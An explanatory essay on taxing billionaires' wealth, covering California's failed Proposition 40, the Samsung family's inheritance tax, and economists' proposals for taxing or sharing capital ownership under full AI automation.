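Income taxes miss most of a founder's gains, because a rise in the value of shares doesn't count as income until the owner sells them. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) reports that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, paid no California income tax on their Alphabet wealth in 2019, 2020 and 2023, because they sold no shares and received no dividends or pay. The state's billionaires pay about 0.2 percent of their wealth in California income tax each year, while their combined wealth grew 144 percent in the three years to the end of 2025. Nationally, the wealth of the richest 0.0002 percent of families (about 400 today) rose from about 2 percent of GDP in the early 1980s to 23.5 percent in 2026.

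Proposition 40 would have taxed billionaires who lived in California on January 1, 2026 at 5 percent of their net worth, with a lower rate for those worth less than $1.1 billion. The tax would have covered assets worldwide but generally excluded real estate, pensions and retirement accounts, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026), the state's official analysis. Billionaires could have paid in 2027, or over five years for an extra charge. Ninety percent of the money would have gone to health care. The measure's sponsor, SEIU-UHW, is a union of health-care workers, so its members had an interest in that spending.

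A one-time 5 percent tax would have limited wealth only slightly. California's billionaires became 31 percent richer in 2025, and at that pace they would have made back the tax in a little over two months.

The effect on control would have been smaller still. If Mark Zuckerberg had paid by selling 5 percent of his Meta shares, his portion of the votes would have fallen from 60.8 to about 59.4 percent, because his ten-vote shares become one-vote shares when he sells them. He would have lost his majority only after eight such taxes. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, argued that the measure's treatment of voting shares could push some founders' rates far above 5 percent, according to InvestmentNews' *California's billionaire tax would cost more than 5%, warns think tank* (2026). If so, extra votes would have been expensive to hold, but Boll and colleagues cite a reply that treats the claim as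 a misunderstanding.

### How much the tax would have raised

Emmanuel Saez, who helped produce the higher estimates, gave the campaign unpaid advice on the tax's design. The lower estimates come from *PROP 40*, a voter guide published by the Hoover Institution, a Stanford research centre whose economists argued against the measure.

| Estimate | Wealth tax revenue | Lost income tax |
|---|---|---|
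| Boll and colleagues, main estimate | $104 billion | $0.15 billion a year |
| Boll and colleagues, if four billionaires left in time | $89 billion | $0.51 billion a year |
| Legislative Analyst’s Office | tens of billions | under $1 billion a year |
| Hoover Institution | about $40 billion | enough to cause a net loss of at least $25 billion |

Much of the gap depends on who had already moved. The sponsors filed the measure 77 days before the residence date. In that time at least six billionaires, including Page and Brin, publicly left California, and the Hoover Institution removes their combined $536 billion from the tax base. Boll and colleagues doubt that many of them had met the state's strict tests for changing residence, and think that only Page, among the state's four richest people, could plausibly argue that he had left in time. Brin, for example, still worked at Alphabet in Silicon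 Valley.

The two sides also disagree about how long California would have kept losing income tax from people who left. Hoover's economists treated the loss as permanent. Boll and colleagues say Hoover's economists used a discount rate of 1.5 percent, at which losing $1 billion a year forever counts as a loss of $67 billion today. Losing $1 billion a year for five years would count as less than $5 billion. Boll and colleagues argue that a tax that is never repeated gives nobody a reason to stay away, so the loss should fade.

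In debate remarks published by Liberty Lens, Hoover economist Joshua Rauh doubted that the tax would happen only once. The measure would have written permission for a wealth tax into the state constitution. His fear of further taxes is reasonable, but they would also raise more revenue. Hoover's net figure includes the lasting losses from people who expect more taxes but the revenue from only one, so it is probably too pessimistic.

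### Whether billionaires move away

The best American evidence on whether billionaires move to avoid taxes comes from state estate taxes. Boll and colleagues cite research finding that these taxes reduce by 35 percent the number of Forbes 400 members who die in a state. The taxes average 8.25 percent for billionaires, so a 5 percent tax announced long in advance might reduce the tax base by about 21 percent. Older billionaires are probably more willing to move, since fewer of them still run a company.

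For annual wealth taxes, the evidence comes from Spain and Switzerland, where rates differ between regions. In both countries, each additional percentage point of tax drives away roughly 10 percent of the taxable wealth. If *ε* is this percentage response and *τ* the tax rate, revenue is proportional to

*τ* × e^(−*ετ*)

which is highest when *τ* = 1/*ε*. A response of 10 gives a rate of 10 percent a year. But people also respond to a wealth tax in other ways, such as reporting less wealth. In Switzerland, the whole response was about 43 percent per point, which would lower the best rate for revenue to 2.3 percent. Boll and colleagues use only the part caused by moving, because they think the Californian rules would have prevented most other avoidance. Both foreign studies are about millionaires, who may behave differently from billionaires.

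Boll and colleagues estimate that if California had taxed billionaires' wealth at 1 percent a year for decades, that wealth would now be about 15 percent lower, not counting the effect of any billionaires moving away. This reduction is a drawback if the tax is meant to raise revenue, but it is the main purpose of a tax meant to limit fortunes. Stopping concentration altogether would require a much higher rate, because the wealth of California's richest families has grown about 7 percentage points a year faster than the average family's income since 1982, though this partly reflects new fortunes replacing old ones.

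Billionaires who leave the state defeat both purposes. Rauh remarked that a state that drives out its billionaires has only exported its inequality. Their departure doesn't reduce their control either, because an owner who moves to Florida still directs the same companies. A federal tax would be harder to avoid by moving, since the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

### How California voted

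Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, according to the count reported on November 9 in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). Billionaires had spent $378 million against it, less than 1 percent of what they would have owed even on Hoover's estimate.

Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. Only another ballot measure can undo it, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins* (2026). The union says it will try again in 2028.

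Money was only one reason for the defeat. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, opposed the tax, as did the state's largest teachers' union. In June SEIU-UHW offered to reduce the rate to 2 percent, but Newsom's office still considered the tax fundamentally flawed. The same voters extended a higher tax rate on incomes above $371,000, and voters in Washington and Colorado supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, ABC News reports. Taxes on high incomes are evidently easier to pass than taxes on wealth, but they collect little from founders who never sell their shares.

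### The tax on Lee Kun-hee's estate

South Korea taxes the largest inheritances at 50 percent, and controlling shareholders' stock at up to 60 percent. Lee Kun-hee died in October 2020 and left about 26 trillion won in shares, property and art. The tax on his estate came to 12 trillion won, about $8 billion. South Korea collected 3.9 trillion won in inheritance tax from everyone in 2020, according to Financial News (2026).

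The family paid the tax in six instalments from 2021 to 2026. Lee Kun-hee's widow, Hong Ra-hee, owed about 3.1 trillion won, and his son Lee Jae-yong, who runs the group, owed 2.9 trillion. Hong and her two daughters sold shares in Samsung companies to pay. The Investor reports that Lee Jae-yong relied on dividends and personal loans and largely avoided selling shares in the main companies. His stake in Samsung Electronics rose from 0.70 to 1.67 percent of the common shares.

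Lee controls Samsung Electronics mainly through other companies. He is a large shareholder of Samsung C&T, which owns a large stake in Samsung Life Insurance, which in turn owns 8.51 percent of Samsung Electronics. Lee, his relatives, executives and affiliated companies together hold 19.7 percent of the votes in Samsung Electronics, according to Nam (2026), in *Samsung chairman to receive Samsung Electronics shares worth $1.94 bil. from mother*.

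The family divided the estate in a way that protected this chain. The heirs split most of the shares in the legal proportions, a third for the widow and two ninths for each of the three children. But Lee Jae-yong received half of his father's shares in Samsung Life and his mother took none, according to 박 (2026), in *상속세 다 낸 삼성家, 지분 재배치…이재용에 삼성전자 4.5조 이동[종합]*. Lee Jae-yong's stake in the insurer rose from 0.06 to 10.44 percent.

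In October 2026 Hong sold her son 7.7 million more Samsung Electronics shares for 1.92 trillion won, to repay loans she had taken out for the tax. She also agreed to give him another 11.2 million in November, on which he will owe perhaps 1.56 trillion won in gift tax, as Nam reports. Together the two transfers increase his direct holding by almost a fifth. Samsung has said that the sale should not be seen as a way to strengthen his control, since it doesn't change the family's total holding.

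The inheritance tax therefore took a great deal of wealth without changing who had control. Having five years to pay helped the family, as did the AI boom at the end of that period. According to Dawn, the family's fortune rose from about $20.1 billion to $45.5 billion in the year to March 2026, a gain of about three times the tax bill. If demand for memory chips had collapsed instead, Lee might have had to sell shares he needed for control.

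An inheritance tax also works slowly. The family paid about 46 percent of the estate. Paying that once every thirty years is roughly equivalent to paying a wealth tax of 2 percent a year. A fortune growing at 5 percent a year would recover in about 13 years, and one growing at 30 percent, which is possible under full automation, would recover in less than two and a half years. A foundation like the Wallenbergs' never owes the tax because it doesn't die, and an owner who lived for centuries would rarely owe it.

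### Taxing capital when machines do the work

Trammell and Patel recommend a high tax on capital, with a rate that rises with the size of the fortune. They first consider a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue divided equally among everyone. Economists like this tax because it takes the same fraction whenever the owner spends the money, so it doesn't discourage saving. But an owner who spends little also pays little tax. The tax limits differences in after-tax income but not in wealth or control, so it would not stop one group from eventually owning all capital.

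A consumption tax with higher rates for bigger spenders would do more, but the rich could wait to spend until a later government lowered the rates. A progressive tax on capital limits wealth directly, and it also limits control if the rates are high enough to make owners sell voting shares.

Such a tax would slow growth more under full automation than it does now. Today, long-run growth comes mostly from technology that makes workers more productive. In the standard growth model, if capital receives a third of income and people save a quarter less, output ends up about 13 percent lower than it would have been, then grows as fast as before. Under full automation, machines would build more machines, so growth would depend directly on how much owners reinvest. If machines returned 30 percent a year and owners reinvested two thirds of that, the economy would grow 20 percent a year. If a tax led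 owners to reinvest a quarter less, it would grow 15 percent a year. After twenty years, output would be 16 times its starting level instead of 38 times.

Voters might accept the smaller economy because it would still be enormous, but a country that taxed capital when its rivals did not would fall behind them.

Trammell and Patel think taxes on large inheritances would do less damage. People generally care less about money they leave to heirs than about money they will spend themselves, and about half of what they leave is left over because they died sooner than they had planned for. Taxing inheritances therefore has less effect on how much people save. Trammell and Patel suggest using the revenue to subsidise small inheritances, perhaps with a payment to every newborn, which would spread wealth as well as limit it.

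### Why capital would leave faster

Owners seldom move a factory, but they can build the next one elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its tax, the investor sends all new investment to the other. They estimate that at 5 percent interest, the low-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after around a decade. At 100 percent interest, this would happen by the end of the first year.

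The exact time depends on which income the investor moves and how quickly capital loses value. Suppose the investor reinvests all income from both countries in the low-tax one. If *r* is the interest rate after depreciation and *δ* the fraction of its value that capital loses each year, the low-tax country holds

2 × ((1 + *r*)/(1 − *δ*))^*t* − 1

times as much as the other after *t* years. The table shows how long it takes for this to reach two.

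| Interest rate | No depreciation | 30% depreciation a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3 years | 1 year |
| 30% | 1.5 years | 8 months |
| 100% | 7 months | 5 months |

AI chips already lose about 30 percent of their value each year, so data centres could relocate quickly even at today's interest rates. But this calculation leaves out the electricity and permits that a new site needs.

Full automation would also remove an important reason to stay, which is that factories need skilled workers nearby. An automated factory could be built almost anywhere, including on the open ocean and eventually in space.

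Governments could agree on a common tax and punish countries that refused to join. The United States used similar pressure in 2010 when it threatened a 30 percent tax on payments to foreign banks that failed to report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Such pressure works because tax havens have small economies. But under full automation, a haven that attracted most of the world's new capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel have only a "tenuous hope" that AI would make governments better at monitoring one another and keeping their promises.

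California's design suggests a partial answer to owners moving assets abroad to avoid tax. It would have taxed residents on assets anywhere in the world, so moving a factory abroad would not have reduced anyone's bill. To avoid the tax, the owner would have had to move, and people care more about where they live than about where their capital is. A national government could tax its citizens in the same way, as long as other countries reported what those citizens owned.

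### Objections to taxing capital

Economists who oppose wealth taxes point to Europe. The Hoover Institution notes that nine of the twelve European countries that had such taxes in 1990 had repealed them by 2025, partly because assets were expensive to value and owners moved or hid them. Boll and colleagues reply that most of these taxes exempted businesses that their owners helped run, an exemption that would cover most of a billionaire's wealth.

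Valuing private companies is difficult, especially when AI changes their prospects from month to month. A sale of shares in February 2026 valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and another in May implied a value of $965 billion. A founder's tax bill could therefore have more than doubled within four months, even if they held the same number of shares.

Hoover also warns that departing founders take future jobs with them. That objection would matter less under full automation, when few people would depend on a job. But where the machines are would matter more, because a government could find it hard to tax or seize capital that had left the country.

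Another objection is that breaking up large fortunes reduces total output if large funds earn higher returns than small ones. Trammell and Patel accept this but think keeping power spread out may be worth the lost output.

### Natural resources, spending and private firms

A tax on land and minerals avoids the two main problems with taxing capital. Owners can't move an oil field abroad, and the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. But the tax can never exceed what the resource earns, because nobody would want to own land that cost more in tax than it brought in rent. Natural resources account for about 5 percent of income, excluding the value of city locations. In the United States, taking all of it would raise about $1.6 trillion a year, or some $4,800 per person, but the other 95 percent of income would remain as unequal as before.

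At first, a resource tax would limit the income and wealth of landowners but hardly affect someone who controlled AI companies. This could change if solar panels and robot factories filled the available land, because nearly all income might then go to resource owners. Trammell and Patel expect this to take a long time.

Governments could slow the growth of the most patient owners' fortunes by requiring individuals to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as American foundations already have to. At high returns, the minimum would have to be much higher than the foundations' 5 percent. In the earlier example of two owners earning 30 percent interest, the patient one spent 3 percent of their fortune each year and the other spent 12 percent. A 5 percent minimum would still let the patient owner's fortune grow faster, while a 12 percent minimum would make both fortunes grow at the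 same rate.

Such a rule would limit the growth of wealth, and therefore of control and income from capital. It would be hard to enforce, though, because an owner could "spend" money on research that later made them richer or more powerful.

Governments could also help small savers get the returns that the rich get. Trammell and Patel suggest letting some banks invest deposits more freely, with stronger insurance for depositors, and making it easier for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public. Governments could also tax private companies at higher rates. In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed merging the leading AI developers into a few huge public companies, or even one, which governments would regulate like utilities.

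Wider access to shares would slow the concentration of wealth but not of control. When SpaceX and Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026, insiders kept most of the votes at both companies.

### Sharing the ownership of AI wealth

In their 2026 survey of policies for an automated economy, Growiec and colleagues favour either universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of productive assets, or a universal basic income paid for by taxing capital. They argue that redistribution has to target the owners of chips and robots, because nearly all income would eventually go to them. They are academic economists in Warsaw and Vienna with a grant from Poland's public research fund, so they have less at stake than the union and the billionaires did in California.

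A basic income and shared ownership of capital can reduce income inequality by the same amount. Suppose all income comes from capital and the Gini coefficient is 0.95. If a government takes half of everyone's capital income and divides it equally as a basic income, the coefficient falls to 0.475, not far above today's American figure of 0.42 before redistribution. The coefficient is also 0.475 if citizens own half of all capital in equal shares and the other half stays as concentrated as before. But the old owners still control all the capital under a basic income and only half under shared ownership, so owners who want to keep control have a reason to prefer paying for a basic income.

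Both policies are harder to apply in countries where foreigners own most of the machines. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality within such a country is the same whether income goes to foreign owners or to AI systems that keep what they earn. The government would have little domestic capital to redistribute, and foreign owners could invest elsewhere if it taxed them heavily.

Trammell and Patel point out that even state ownership of all capital would not require central planning, because AI entrepreneurs could compete using the state's capital. State ownership would eliminate private fortunes but leave control with whoever ran the state.

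Universal basic capital also needs rules about who can sell and who votes. If people could sell their shares, some would sell to pay for present needs, and patient buyers would gradually collect the shares. Trammell and Patel therefore consider a maximum rate of spending, to stop people from using up the assets they and their children would live on. If a public fund held the shares instead, its managers would vote for everyone, as index-fund managers mostly do now, unless the law let citizens vote their own portions.
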